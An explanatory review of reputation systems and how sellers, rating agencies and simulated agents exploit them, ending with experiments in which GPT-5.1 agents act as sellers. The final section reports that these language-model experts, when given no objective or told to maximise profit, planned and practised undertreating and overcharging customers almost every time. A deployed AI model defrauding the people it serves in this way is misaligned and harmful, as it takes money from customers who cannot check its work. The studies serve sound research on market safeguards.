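For the beta score the calculation is short. Suppose buyers trust sellers with a score of at least T. A seller that starts at T, fails once and then succeeds θ times will be back at T if its success rate over those θ + 1 deals is also T. So

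θ / (θ + 1) = T, which gives θ = T / (1 − T)

At a threshold of 0.8, four good deals offset one bad one, however long the seller has been trading. The seller needs to know only the score it wants to keep, not the buyer's settings.

Giving recent ratings more weight seems like the natural defence, and it exposes a sudden change of conduct. Suppose each new rating reduces the weight of all earlier ones by a tenth. If a seller with a hundred good ratings then fails five times in a row, its score drops to 0.58, compared with 0.94 without the discount. But the discount also lowers honest sellers' scores. Because old successes fade along with old failures, even a perfect record can't score above about 0.92, and one accident lowers the score to 0.83. Without the discount, the seller would still have 0.98 after the same accident.

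Against a cheat that spaces out its failures, discounting does much less. Salehi-Abari and White studied two systems that favour recent ratings, Regret and FIRE. The table shows the number of good deals needed for each bad one. (The Regret figures are upper limits, and the FIRE figures are for one medium-length memory.)

| Threshold | Beta | Regret | FIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
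| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 5.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 19 | 9.4 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 39 | 13.8 |

Regret looks stricter than the beta score only because it uses a different scale, from −1 to 1. A trust value of 0.8 on that scale corresponds to a success rate of 90 per cent, and the beta score also requires nine good deals at a threshold of 0.9. In FIRE, a shorter memory helps the cheat. At a threshold of 0.8, the cheat needed 7.8 good deals with the longest memory that Salehi-Abari and White tried and 4.4 with the shortest. With the short memory, trust fell further after each failure but recovered sooner.

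Yu and Singh's system has separate settings for gaining and losing trust. With a gain of 0.1 and a loss of 0.2, a failure takes a seller from 0.8 to 0.75, and each good deal then closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1. Three good deals bring the seller to 0.82. With harsher settings, a gain of 0.025 and a loss of 0.35, the seller needs 18 good deals to recover. Salehi-Abari and White prove that for any such settings, a fixed number of good deals is always enough to make up for a failure, so a seller that knows the settings can keep cheating and rebuilding its trust indefinitely.

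Their alternative, AER, changes the rates after every failure. Each one makes the next loss larger and every later gain smaller. Starting from the same 0.1 and 0.2, and with the rate of adjustment used in their simulations, their formula gives the following number of good deals, rounded up, to recover from each successive failure:

4, 8, 15, 30, 66

The seller can always earn forgiveness, but it takes longer each time, with no upper limit. No fixed cycle of building a good record and then exploiting it therefore works indefinitely.

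AER is hard on honest sellers who sometimes make mistakes, because it doesn't distinguish accidents from fraud and the rates never recover. A careful seller that fails once in 50 deals has, on average, 49 good deals between failures. That is enough to bring its trust back to the threshold after the fourth failure but not after the fifth, and from then on its trust will usually be below the threshold. Any seller with a steady error rate eventually ends up in the same position.

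The theorem also assumes that the seller keeps its identity. Under the same settings, a new account needs 16 good deals to climb from zero to 0.8. A cheat would therefore recover from its first three failures, then abandon the account after the fourth, when recovery would take 30 good deals. AER would still make cheating harder, because the cheat would need roughly 16 good deals at the start of each account for every few bad ones, but the penalty would never grow large enough to be a real deterrent.

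### The last sale

A seller about to leave the market has no further use for its reputation. Suppose a seller makes one sale of 100 per period, with the usual profit of 25. Cheating earns it an extra 75 now and, let's say, costs it all future business. If β is the chance that it will still be trading in the next period, the future business is worth

25β / (1 − β)

This exceeds 75 only if β is above 0.75. A seller that is 90 per cent likely to continue has 225 to lose and stays honest. One that is 50 per cent likely to continue has only 25 to lose, and one making its last sale has nothing to lose. Free re-entry has much the same effect as a low β, because a seller that can easily start again has little reason to protect any one account.

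Kerr and Cohen consider the exit problem extremely difficult and think it affects most trust systems. If everyone knows when the market will close, the problem can spread to earlier days. Buyers won't trust an opportunistic seller on the last day, so the seller has no reason to protect its reputation the day before. Uncertainty about when a seller will leave, or a real chance that it is honest by nature, keeps trust from collapsing completely.

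Data from the auction site eBay fit part of this picture. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) followed the feedback histories of a panel of sellers. Sellers received more negative feedback just before leaving than over their careers as a whole, and those with lower reputations were more likely to leave. A seller's weekly sales grew by about 5 per cent before the first negative rating and shrank by about 8 per cent after it. Later negative ratings arrived 25 per cent faster than the first and had much less effect on sales.

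Some of these sellers were probably exploiting their good records. But a seller who falls ill or runs out of money may also ship late, collect complaints and then close the shop, without having planned to. The faster arrival of later complaints is simpler to explain, since a seller whose record is already damaged has less to protect and may take less care.

The earlier working paper, Cabral and Hortacsu (2004), raises the possibility that sellers who leave with bad records return under new identities. It also describes sellers who "buy" a reputation by making purchases, which could also earn favourable feedback in the period studied. This is a variant of the value problem, since feedback earned as a buyer is little evidence of the ability to sell.

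### Rating agencies with a good name

Companies that rate other people's products face the same temptation, and they are more like an adviser who sells knowledge. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave high grades to many securities backed by risky home loans. The agencies argued that concern for their reputations would keep them from ever deliberately inflating a grade. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) tests this argument in a formal model and finds that it holds only if a large enough share of the agency's income comes from something other than rating complex products. Otherwise the agency inflates some ratings, and once its reputation is good enough it inflates all of them.

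In the model, an issuer brings a new product each period, which is good with probability λ. The rating agency can see the product's quality, but investors can't. The issuer pays only for a good rating, because nobody will finance a product with a bad one. Some agencies are always honest, while others lie when it is profitable. If investors buy a bad product with a good rating, they find out, and the agency loses its reputation and all its future business.

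Lo (2010), in *Reputation and Competition for Information Intermediaries*, restates the condition under which an agency with a very good reputation always lies. Call the fee for a fully trusted good rating 1, and let β now be the value today of one unit of income next period. An opportunistic agency that approves everything earns 1 now and survives to the next period only if the product was good. Its business is worth V = 1 + λβV, or

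V = 1 / (1 − λβ)

When a bad product arrives, refusing it means giving up 1 now in order to keep βV. Lying is better if 1 is greater than β/(1 − λβ), which simplifies to

1 + λ < 1/β

If half the products are good, the agency lies whenever β is below two thirds. That is a low value, so this part of the model applies to agencies that are impatient or rarely make deals. It applies more widely when most products are bad. If only a tenth are good (λ = 0.1), lying is better for any β below about 0.91.

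A good reputation makes lying more tempting because it has little further to rise. If investors think a rating agency is equally likely to be honest or opportunistic, and expect an opportunist to approve everything, its approval raises the chance that a product is good only from 50 to 67 per cent, so its fee is small. Refusing a bad product would prove the agency honest and let it charge the full fee afterwards. Once investors trust the agency almost completely, it can collect nearly the full fee for approving a bad product, and another refusal would improve its reputation very little. An opportunistic agency therefore has a reason to refuse some bad products while it is building its reputation and to approve them all once it is trusted.

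Outside income makes lying less attractive if a lie puts that income at risk too. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.6, the fully trusted agency in the calculation above would lie. If it also earned a sixth of a rating fee each period from business that depended on its good name, it would be indifferent between lying and telling the truth. If it earned more than that, it would tell the truth.

The evidence for the model is suggestive. Mathis and colleagues found that, other things being equal, the share of subprime mortgage securities to which the three main agencies gave the top grade rose over the eight years they studied. The share would be expected to rise if rating such products had become a major source of income, but it would also have risen if the agencies had honestly overestimated the housing market. *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, by Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, reaches a compatible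 conclusion by modelling an economy that moves between boom and recession. In that economy, the value of a reputation depends partly on fees and default rates, and ratings tend to be less accurate in booms.

An agency can also have one reputation with investors and another with the issuers who hire it. In *Reputations and Credit Ratings*, Baghai and Becker studied Standard & Poor's after a procedural mistake shut it out of much of the market for rating securities backed by commercial mortgages. Standard & Poor's then eased its standards relative to other agencies and recovered part of its lost business. Its ratings became more lenient after its reputation was damaged, whereas in the model an agency is most lenient when its reputation is high. Both cases make sense if issuers choose the agency and prefer a lenient one.

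Lo (2012), in *Reputation and Competition among Information Intermediaries*, finds that rating agencies lie more often when there are two than when there is one. Agencies earn most of their profit from rating good products, and competition for the issuers of those products lowers the fee, which makes a good reputation worth less. The profit from lying for a bad issuer doesn't fall as much, because an agency that is undecided about lying already charges such issuers all that a good rating is worth to them. Lo contrasts this with earlier work on ordinary product markets, where competition can strengthen reputation because dissatisfied customers can go elsewhere.

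### When a record of honesty pays

The sellers and agencies above have a reputation for delivering good results. In *A Reputation for Honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020) consider a reputation for doing what one has announced, flattering or not. A translation service could earn a perfect record of this kind by admitting that it can only provide a rough draft this week, and then providing one.

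In the main example, a long-lived firm meets a new customer in every period. The firm first learns whether its production cost is low or high, then announces whether it will deliver high or low quality. The customer decides whether to trust it. Later customers see only whether the firm kept its word. The firm is either honest, meaning it always does what it announced, or opportunistic. When a customer trusts it, high quality earns the firm 1 if its cost is low and −1 if its cost is high, while low quality earns it 2 at the customer's expense. If the customer doesn't trust it, low quality earns it nothing.

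Suppose costs are low 80 per cent of the time. A firm with a reputation for always delivering high quality has to do so even when costs are high, and earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A firm with a reputation for honesty can promise high quality when costs are low and admit to low quality when they are high, and earns an average of 0.8 if customers believe it.

Whether customers believe it depends on whether they think the firm occasionally has no choice about quality. A contractor may be too ill to do good work, for example, or an inspection may force a firm to do its best. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that if customers think this, a sufficiently patient firm can secure an average of nearly 0.8 in every equilibrium. If each kind of constraint occurs in 1 per cent of periods, the guaranteed average for a very patient firm is about 0.78.

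The proof depends on how customers learn. A customer who distrusts a promise must think there is a substantial chance that the firm is an opportunist about to break it. If the firm then keeps its word, later customers become more confident that it is honest. This can happen only a limited number of times before customers trust the firm's promises, and the limit doesn't depend on how patient the firm is. A patient firm can therefore afford the early losses.

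If the firm can always choose either quality, there is also an equilibrium in which it earns nothing. Customers assume that anyone who promises high quality is probably an opportunist, so an honest firm does better by announcing low quality every time, and nobody tests the assumption. Occasional constraints on the firm's choice rule this out. An honest firm will sometimes have only high quality to offer and must say so, which means customers can no longer treat a promise of high quality as almost certain proof of dishonesty.

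In an extension closer to claims of competence, the firm chooses its effort, sees the product's quality, and announces that quality before the customer decides. Honesty again secures a patient firm a high payoff, provided that any level of effort can produce any level of quality. Under this condition, an honest firm will eventually make every possible announcement, however much effort it makes.

These results depend on several conditions that the cheats in Kerr and Cohen's market could avoid. The firm must keep one identity, expect to trade for a long time, and face customers who learn promptly whether it kept its word. The record can be noisy, but broken promises must produce a different pattern of signals from kept ones, so the proof doesn't cover work that customers can't judge.

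Even where the theorem applies, it only sets a minimum for what a patient firm can earn, and the firm may still be dishonest at times. An opportunist can always match an honest firm's income by copying its conduct, and it may earn more by breaking its word when a particular sale makes that worthwhile.

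## Agents who build a reputation by talking about themselves and others

A firm can earn a reputation for honesty if customers can see whether it kept its word. Agents who have no such record of one another have to judge by what they hear, including what each agent says about itself. *A Reputation Game Simulation* (Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm, 2022) explores this situation with simulated agents that do nothing but discuss one another's honesty.

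Each agent in the game has a hidden honesty level, the share of its statements that express what it believes, and wants the others to think that level is high. The game is about honesty rather than competence, so it applies to competence claims only by analogy. As in the game, a seller who praises itself, flatters clients or runs down rivals depends on listeners who can't check what it says.

### How a hearer weighs a message

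In each round, every agent starts one conversation by picking a partner and a topic. The topic is the honesty of a third agent or of one of the two speakers. Each speaker then gives an opinion in the form of two numbers, the honest statements and the lies they attribute to the agent under discussion. That agent's reputation with the speaker is its beta score, with honest statements counted as good experiences and lies as bad ones.

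An honest speaker passes on its own two numbers, while a liar sends different ones. The hearer estimates the probability y that the message is honest, starting from r, the speaker's current reputation with that hearer:

y = 1 / [1 + R(1/r − 1)]

R is the likelihood of the message if the speaker is lying, divided by its likelihood if the speaker is honest. If the message gives no clue, R is 1 and y equals r. An ordinary hearer looks for three clues:

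- **Blushing.** One lie in ten visibly gives the speaker away, and the hearer then sets y to 0. If the speaker doesn't blush, R falls slightly, to 0.9.
- **Confession.** If a speaker describes itself as less honest than the hearer had thought, the hearer sets y to 1, reasoning that a liar would have made itself look better.
- **Surprise.** The hearer distrusts messages that are far from its own belief. It measures how much information it would gain by adopting the message outright, divides this by a scale of what it finds normal, and multiplies R by half the square of the result. The scale starts at 1 and follows the median surprise of the last ten messages.

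The hearer then mixes two conclusions. With weight y, it credits the speaker with an honest statement and adds the message's numbers to its own record of the topic, leaving out anything the speaker had already told it. With weight 1 − y, it ignores the content and records a lie by the speaker. An agent can store only two numbers about each agent, so it keeps the pair that preserves as much of this mixed belief as possible.

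### Why modest lies work better

Enßlin and colleagues give an example in which a hearer credits a speaker with 7 honest statements and 5 lies, a reputation of 0.57. The speaker then describes itself to this hearer for the first time and claims 23 honest statements and 1 lie. A hearer who fully believes the boast raises the speaker's reputation to 0.82. A hearer who gives the boast a weight of 0.57, equal to the speaker's reputation, raises that reputation to 0.69 and becomes less certain of it than before, because the boast might be a lie.

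An ordinary hearer is harder to impress. The boast has a surprise of 7.1, which makes R about 23 and y only 6 per cent. The table applies the same formulas to other things the speaker might have said, with the hearer's scale at 1. (The reputations leave out the small error from storing the result as two numbers.)

| What the speaker says about itself | Probability of honesty, y | New reputation |
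|---|---|---|
| 23 honest statements and 1 lie | 6% | 0.55 |
| 10 honest statements and 5 lies | 99% | 0.63 |
| Either claim, with a blush | 0% | 0.53 |
| 3 honest statements and 9 lies | 100% | 0.44 |

The modest boast succeeds where the big one backfires, and it is typical of the lies told in the game. A liar guesses what the hearer already believes, then adds some honest statements if it is talking about itself or a friend, or some lies if it is talking about an enemy. It aims for an average surprise of about 0.3 times its own scale. *Reputation Communication from an Information Perspective* (2022), by the same researchers, reports that an early version, in which liars distorted their own beliefs instead of the hearer's, failed badly. Those lies surprised hearers more than honest statements did.

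A confession damages a speaker's reputation more than a blush does, because being caught in a lie by a blush adds one lie to the speaker's record, while the confession in the table adds nine. Agents in this game therefore have little reason to be frank about their own faults, much like Backus and Little's advisers, who lost nothing by guessing wrongly instead of admitting ignorance.

A liar can weaken a sceptical hearer's surprise test by making outrageous claims until they seem normal. If six of the last ten messages the hearer received were as surprising as the big boast, the test's scale would rise to about 4. The same boast would then get a y of 49 per cent and lift the speaker's reputation to about 0.67.

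Enßlin and colleagues tested this by having one agent claim near-perfect honesty 75 times, without blushing, to three honest hearers. When the hearers were isolated, the two with neutral or low opinions of the boaster trusted it less at first. After five rounds, their scales and the boaster's reputation had begun to rise. The most sceptical hearer changed its mind the most, because the claims were furthest from its belief and so inflated its scale the most. The effect eventually faded as the claim stopped being new information.

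When the hearers could talk to one another, two of them came to trust each other and distrust the boaster. The third fell out with them and believed the boaster even more than when it had been alone. All three ended up distrusting the boaster when one of them was a "smart" hearer, which also judges whether a message looks more like the speaker's real opinion or what the speaker wants it to think.

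### Flattery, self-praise and slander

The main experiments follow three agents called Red, Cyan and Black for 300 rounds. Cyan is honest 80 per cent of the time and Black 97 per cent. Red is mostly dishonest, though the paper gives its honesty as 27 per cent in one place and 14 per cent in another. Red's strategy varies, while the other two choose partners and topics at random, as ordinary agents do.

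Each of the six basic strategies changes one or two of Red's habits. Enßlin and colleagues show one run of each:

- A strategic Red seeks out the agents with the best reputations. It convinced Black that Cyan was untrustworthy, but its own confessions kept its reputation low.
- An egocentric Red talks mostly about itself. This made it confess more often, so the others found it out sooner.
- A flattering Red makes its partner the topic and praises it. It did slightly better, mainly because it seldom discussed itself and so seldom confessed.
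- A shameless Red never blushes. Its reputation rose slightly and Black's fell considerably.
- An aggressive Red talks only about its enemies, and badly damaged Cyan's reputation.
- A deceptive Red always lies. It never confessed, and reached the highest reputation of the six.

The game is chaotic, so different random choices could have changed this ranking. The evidence is better for the deceptive strategy and four combinations built on it, because the researchers ran each of them 100 times and did the same with an ordinary Red for comparison.

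| Red's strategy | What Red does | Average reputation | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Sometimes tells the truth | 0.2 | Mostly near 0.2, occasionally up to 0.9 |
| Deceptive | Always lies | 0.4 | Mostly 0.05 to 0.3, with a second peak above 0.95 |
| Clever | Always lies, and is a smart hearer | 0.4 | Much like deceptive |
| Manipulative | Clever, flatters, and prefers partners with poor reputations | Highest of the six | Above 0.95 nearly five times as often as clever |
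| Dominant | Clever, and praises itself to the agents with the best reputations | 0.4 | Widest of all, above 0.95 ten times as often as clever |
| Destructive | Clever, never blushes, and slanders enemies to the agents with the best reputations | 0.45 | One broad peak near 0.5 |

Lying all the time doubled Red's average reputation, and the more elaborate strategies added less on average. This result depends on hearers treating a confession as certain truth but drawing no conclusion when an agent never confesses. A hearer who noticed that Red had never said anything unflattering about itself might have become suspicious.

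The strategies harm the other agents in different ways. A manipulative Red flattered Black and Cyan, which made them overestimate their own honesty. Red also became the preferred friend of both (a friend is an agent that speaks of you more favourably than others do), while Black and Cyan became lasting enemies of each other. A dominant Red concentrated on Black and confused it so much that Black's reputation often fell below 0.05. A destructive Red often left Black or Cyan with no reputation, so it could outrank them with a middling one.

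Even when Red was ordinary, Black's average reputation was about 0.65, far below its true honesty of 0.97, and its scores clustered around 0.93 and 0.33. Black nearly always said what it believed, so it contradicted the others more often than a liar who echoed their opinions. They took the disagreement as a sign of lying. Enßlin and colleagues call this the Cassandra syndrome, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed.

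### Believing one's own praise

An agent also keeps a record of its own honesty. It knows which of its statements were lies, but it also listens to other agents' opinions of it. If Red lies to persuade Cyan that Red is honest, Cyan may later repeat this to Red in good faith. Red doesn't remember where the opinion came from, so it treats its own lie as new evidence of its honesty.

A little over halfway through the flattering run, Red's opinion of itself had risen to match its inflated reputation. From then on, Red believed its own overclaim, so even its honest statements about itself repeated the inflated figure and no longer harmed it. Across the 100 runs, a Red that never told the truth still rated its own honesty at 0.26 on average.

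The largest self-deceptions occurred in some of the dominant runs, in which Red kept asking the most trusted agent for its opinion of Red. In one run, before Red came to believe its own image, the gap between what it knew and what it heard about itself raised its surprise scale to about a hundred times the normal level. Agents use the same scale to decide how big their lies should be, so Red called itself perfectly honest and its enemies complete liars. Such claims raise the other agents' scales too, so they tell bigger lies and become worse at detecting lies.

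This is a plausible way for a seller to lose track of its real ability, but it follows directly from the design, in which agents give weight to what others say about a fact they could count themselves and can't trace an opinion to its source. Self-deception also isn't necessary for success. *Behavioral Influence of Social Self Perception in a Sociophysical Simulation* (Sigler, Kainz and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that ignores what others say about it and so always knows how honest it has been. Before speaking, it imagines how the hearer would react to the truth and to three possible lies, allows for the risk of blushing, and sends the message it expects to be best for its reputation.

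Over 100 runs against two ordinary agents, the agent told the truth in about 14 per cent of conversations, yet the others put its honesty at around 50 per cent. The results varied widely, and the agent did best when it guessed the others' beliefs accurately. It also learned to fake confessions. In the earlier example, a speaker with a reputation of 0.57 could claim 7 honest statements and 5.5 lies (the counts need not be whole numbers). This claim is slightly worse than the hearer's opinion of the speaker, so the hearer is certain it is true, and the speaker's reputation rises to 0.58.

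### A larger group

Kainz, Bœhm and colleagues (2022), in *Information and Agreement in the Reputation Game Simulation*, ran the game with 50 ordinary agents, whose honesty levels were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Over 100 runs of 300 rounds, most agents' reputations among those they had talked to were within 0.1 of their true honesty. So gossip can produce fairly accurate reputations even when half of all statements are lies.

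The errors were largest at the extremes. Some of the most honest agents ended up with reputations as strong liars. The most extreme liars had better reputations than agents who told the truth about 8 per cent of the time, again seemingly because the extreme liars never confessed. These liars were also unusually well informed, because nobody knew what they really believed and so nobody could tailor a lie to them.

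On average, the group overrated agents whose honesty was below about 35 per cent and underrated those above it. Kainz and colleagues conclude that damaging others' reputations is easier than improving one's own by lying. That may be right, but honest agents also lost credibility for disagreeing with the group, and the runs don't separate this from the effect of slander.

### Finding false witnesses

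In the reputation game, several agents can repeat one lie until it looks like independent evidence. Yu and Singh avoid this in *Detecting Deception in Reputation Management* by letting witnesses report only their own dealings. A buyer who knows nothing about a seller asks its contacts, who either report their own experience with the seller or refer the buyer to someone else.

A witness can still lie about what it experienced. Yu and Singh consider three ways of distorting a true rating x between 0 and 1, where α sets the size of an exaggeration:

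- Complementary: 1 − x
- Exaggerated positive: x + α(1 − x)
- Exaggerated negative: x − αx/(1 − α)

With α at 0.1, a true rating of 0.8 becomes 0.20, 0.82 or 0.71.

Their defence adapts the weighted majority algorithm, a method for learning which advisers to follow. The buyer gives each witness an initial weight of 1. As in the system of theirs that Kerr and Cohen tested, a testimony separates belief in the seller, disbelief and uncertainty. The buyer multiplies the first two by the witness's weight and adds whatever this removes to the uncertainty, so a discredited witness counts as one who knows very little. After dealing with the seller, the buyer forms its own rating ρ, converts each testimony into a probability p, and multiplies the witness's weight by

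θ = 1 − |p − ρ|/2

The 2 is one setting for how harshly to punish errors. If the buyer's own rating is 0.8, a complementary witness reports 0.2, so it is off by 0.6 and keeps 70 per cent of its weight. After five such errors, it has 17 per cent left. A witness who said 0.82 loses 1 per cent each time, which is reasonable because its lie hardly matters.

Yu and Singh simulated 100 agents, of whom 70 were honest witnesses and 10 used each kind of distortion. One agent made a query in each cycle. After 5,000 cycles, the complementary witnesses' average weight had fallen to about 0.2, and the average error in buyers' predictions had fallen from 0.31 to about 0.17. The average error was below 0.05 after 8,000 cycles.

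Asking more witnesses helped much less. At 5,000 cycles, going from one witness to six reduced the error from 20 to 17 per cent. Yu and Singh suggest this is because few witnesses gave complementary ratings and because learning whom to trust mattered more than how many witnesses were asked.

### When most witnesses lie

The experiment didn't include a case where most witnesses lie. As an example of one, suppose an honest witness reports a belief of 0.8 that a seller is trustworthy, a belief of 0.1 that it isn't, and an uncertainty of 0.1. Two liars swap the first two numbers. If all three witnesses have full weight, the rule for combining testimony gives the buyer a belief of 0.18 that the seller is trustworthy and 0.82 that it isn't. Once the liars' weights have fallen to 0.2, those beliefs are 0.75 and 0.16.

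The method can therefore work even when most witnesses lie, because the buyer judges them by its own experience instead of by whether they agree with one another. But the buyer has to try a seller to learn whether witnesses lied about it. False praise leads the buyer to try a bad seller and discover the lie, whereas slander may keep the buyer away from a good one, so it never learns that the witnesses lied.

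Colluders have other ways around the method. Each buyer keeps its own weights, so a gang can lie to each buyer once before that buyer learns to distrust it. A witness who registers under a new name starts again with the full weight of a witness who has never been wrong. A large enough gang can also succeed with low weights, and in the example about ten liars with weights of 0.2 are enough to outvote the honest witness.

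The reputation game is more vulnerable to a majority of liars because its agents rarely learn the truth directly. An ordinary hearer's surprise scale depends on the median of its last ten messages, so extreme lies start to seem normal once they make up more than half of what it hears. When Enßlin and colleagues added one or two more mostly dishonest agents, the dishonest agents' reputations tended to rise and fall together, more strongly when there were more of them. The liars easily became friends and praised one another without needing to coordinate, and the confusion each caused made the others' lies harder to detect. The special strategies still helped the agents that used them in these larger groups, though less than with three agents, and slander now gave Red a higher average reputation than flattery did.

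Yu and Singh's method also has a problem with work that buyers can't judge, even if no witness lies. Suppose a customer who can't read Finnish rates a fluent but wrong translation 0.9, after a witness who can read Finnish warned that the service deserved 0.2. The update treats the warning as a large error and cuts that witness's weight by 35 per cent, while witnesses who were fooled like the customer keep theirs.

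## Language-model sellers under ratings, liability and deposits

Ratings depend on what buyers can find out, which differed between two experiments with language-model agents. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studied sellers whose customers learn only whether their problem has gone away. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied sellers whose customers learn the true quality of every product after buying it. Many sellers cheated in both markets without being told to.

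### Repairs that the buyer cannot judge

Erlei and Meub's market has four sellers, which they call experts, and four consumers, all run by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Each consumer has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, but doesn't know which it is. An expert can diagnose it perfectly at no cost. The expert then chooses between a cheap treatment, which costs it 2 and solves only small problems, and an expensive one, which costs it 6 and solves both kinds. The consumer gains 10 if the treatment works and nothing if it doesn't, and pays either way. A consumer who stays out of the market earns 1.6, and an expert without customers earns nothing.

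Each expert posts a price for each treatment before the consumers choose whom to visit. It can then defraud a customer in three ways:

- Undertreatment means giving the cheap treatment for a big problem, which stays unsolved.
- Overtreatment means giving the expensive treatment for a small problem.
- Overcharging means giving the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one.

A bill for the expensive treatment implies that the expert did the expensive work and that the problem required it. A consumer whose problem remains knows something went wrong, but one who paid the high price and whose problem is gone can't tell whether the bill was honest. The treatment is therefore a credence good, like the translated contract, except that the buyer can see whether it worked. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, ran the original version of this experiment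 with 936 students.

With no rules, an expert that cares only about profit always gives the cheap treatment and bills for the expensive one. The cheap treatment solves half the problems, so a consumer billed P for the expensive one expects to gain 5 − P. Prices are whole numbers, so the consumer will pay at most 3. At that price the expert earns 1 and the consumer gains 2, for a market total of 12 a round. Honest treatment would produce 24, because it always solves the problem and costs 4 on average.

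In theory, either of two rules restores the full 24. Under verifiability, consumers can check which treatment they received, so the expert has to charge the price for that treatment. If the prices are 3 and 7, the expert earns 1 from either treatment and has no reason to choose the wrong one. Consumers should therefore look for experts with equal markups. Under liability, the expert must solve the problem. It can still overcharge, but this only moves money from the consumer to the expert, and competition should hold the price to about 5.

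### One round

Erlei and Meub ran 50 one-round markets for each combination of rule and instruction. They gave some experts no objective and told others to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness, or to maximise the combined payoff of expert and customer.

Without rules, the experts with no objective and those told to maximise their own payoff always planned to undertreat and overcharge. Erlei and Meub could observe these plans because they asked each expert, before the consumers chose, how it would treat every consumer. These experts charged 7 or 8 for the expensive treatment and no consumer visited them, so they never carried out their plans. Only the experts maximising the combined payoff attracted nearly all consumers, with average prices of 2 and 6.

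Verifiability changed who traded, but not in the way the theory predicts. The experts given no objective charged 4 and 7 on average. Those prices make the cheap treatment more profitable, so a consumer could expect to gain only 1 from buying, compared with 1.6 from staying at home, yet every consumer bought. The experts told to maximise their own payoff charged 5 and 9, an equal markup that removes the reason to cheat, and no consumer bought. Staying away was the right choice, because these experts also planned widespread fraud, even though it earned them nothing extra. But the consumers seem to have compared price levels rather than worked out which experts had a reason to cheat.

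Liability brought every consumer into the market, whatever instructions the experts had, but it did little to hold down prices. Experts given no objective, or told to maximise their own payoff, charged about 8 for either treatment. That left the consumer with 2, barely more than the outside option, and the expert with an average of 4.

### Sixteen rounds

Erlei and Meub then ran 15 markets per condition for 16 rounds each. They left out liability because it had already solved the problem in one round. Prices fell during the first few rounds and most consumers started to buy, but experts that were not told to consider the customer kept cheating.

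The table compares them with the students in markets with competition but neither verifiability nor liability. "Reputation" here means consumers can recognise each expert and remember their own dealings with it. The last two columns are for markets without reputation.

| Experts | Big problems undertreated, no reputation | Big problems undertreated, with reputation | Average price paid | Customers per active expert |
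|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 73% | 64% | 5.35 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 100% | 87% | 4.66 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 100% | 3.95 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 5% | 4.37 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.1, combined payoff | 6% | 3% | 3.43 | 3.5 |

People differ from one another much more than copies of one model do. In Dulleck and colleagues' simplest market, without safeguards or competition, 27 per cent of the students acting as sellers gave the right treatment in every round. The GPT-5.1 experts nearly all cheated or nearly all behaved honestly, depending on one sentence in their instructions. GPT-5.1 consumers also mostly chose the cheapest expert, so buyers in such a market may have little experience with other experts.

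### Why private reputation did little

Reputation reduced undertreatment only from 100 to 87 per cent among experts with no objective, and had no effect on experts maximising their own payoff. Several features of the market limited its effect. An expert that always gives the cheap treatment still solves the problem half the time, so half its customers have no complaint. Each consumer learned only from its own purchases, as in Tran and Cohen's system, which was the easiest for cheats to exploit. If all four experts undertreat everyone, an unhappy customer has no better expert to switch to.

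The consumers also made little use of what they did learn. At the average price charged by the identifiable experts maximising their own payoff, a purchase was worth about 0.9 to the consumer. Staying out would have earned the consumer 1.6, but consumers bought 78 per cent of the time. All the agents knew that the market would close after round 16, so the problem of the last sale also applied.

Dulleck and colleagues suggest that undetected cheating explains why reputation was weak in their experiment too. They contrast their experiment with earlier ones by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, in which buyers always noticed cheating and reputation had a large effect. Among the students, without competition or any other safeguard, reputation made buyers more trusting, raising the share who bought from 45 to 63 per cent, but undertreatment barely changed, at 53 per cent without reputation and 56 per cent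 with it.

Erlei and Meub report that reputation also had large but opposite effects on income. Over 16 rounds, it cut consumers' total earnings from 160 to 55 when experts were maximising their own payoff, and raised them from 103 to 184 when experts had no objective. These differences are probably due more to the mix of problems than to reputation. Payoff-maximising experts undertreated every big problem with or without reputation, and prices were nearly the same. The published averages are therefore consistent only if about 69 per cent of the treated problems were small without reputation and about 48 per cent with it, whereas the design called for 50 per cent in both.

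The same fault affects the comparison with people. Erlei and Meub calculate that markets without reputation achieved 47 per cent of the possible gains when GPT-5.1 experts had no objective, and 13 per cent with the students. But the GPT-5.1 consumers happened to get favourable problems, and the student sellers could earn 1.6 by not trading, which lowers their score for the same amount of trade. If half of all problems are big, the reported fraud rates imply that an average sale created about 3.0 in value with the GPT-5.1 experts and 3.7 with the students, who sometimes did the expensive work when a customer needed it.

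Verifiability is hard to assess for similar reasons. In the repeated markets, it left undertreatment at 97 per cent or more among experts with no concern for the customer. Erlei and Meub also found that it often lowered total income, but in the worst case, where experts had no objective and no reputation, about 60 per cent of the treated problems seem to have been big. They say verifiability helps people a lot, whereas Dulleck and colleagues call its effect minor at best. Competition largely explains the difference. Verifiability raised the students' efficiency from 13 to 34 per cent when buyers could choose between sellers, but had no effect when they couldn't.

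### Telling sellers to be fair

Instructing the experts to care about the customer almost eliminated undertreatment, so the model was evidently able to treat customers properly. But an expert's owner might not want to give that instruction. Without verifiability or reputation, experts told to be fair earned nothing on average and those maximising the combined payoff lost 0.8 a round, while those told to maximise their own payoff earned 1.3 and those with no objective earned 2.0.

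Under verifiability, the fair experts earned more than the two kinds that cheated. They made 0.85 a round without reputation and 1.15 with it, while the cheats made 0.54 to 0.87. The fair experts could charge 5.80 for an average treatment, whereas competition had pushed the cheats' prices below 3. But all the experts in a market had the same instruction. In a mixed market, a fair expert might lose its customers to a cheat that charged half as much, because the consumers were so sensitive to price.

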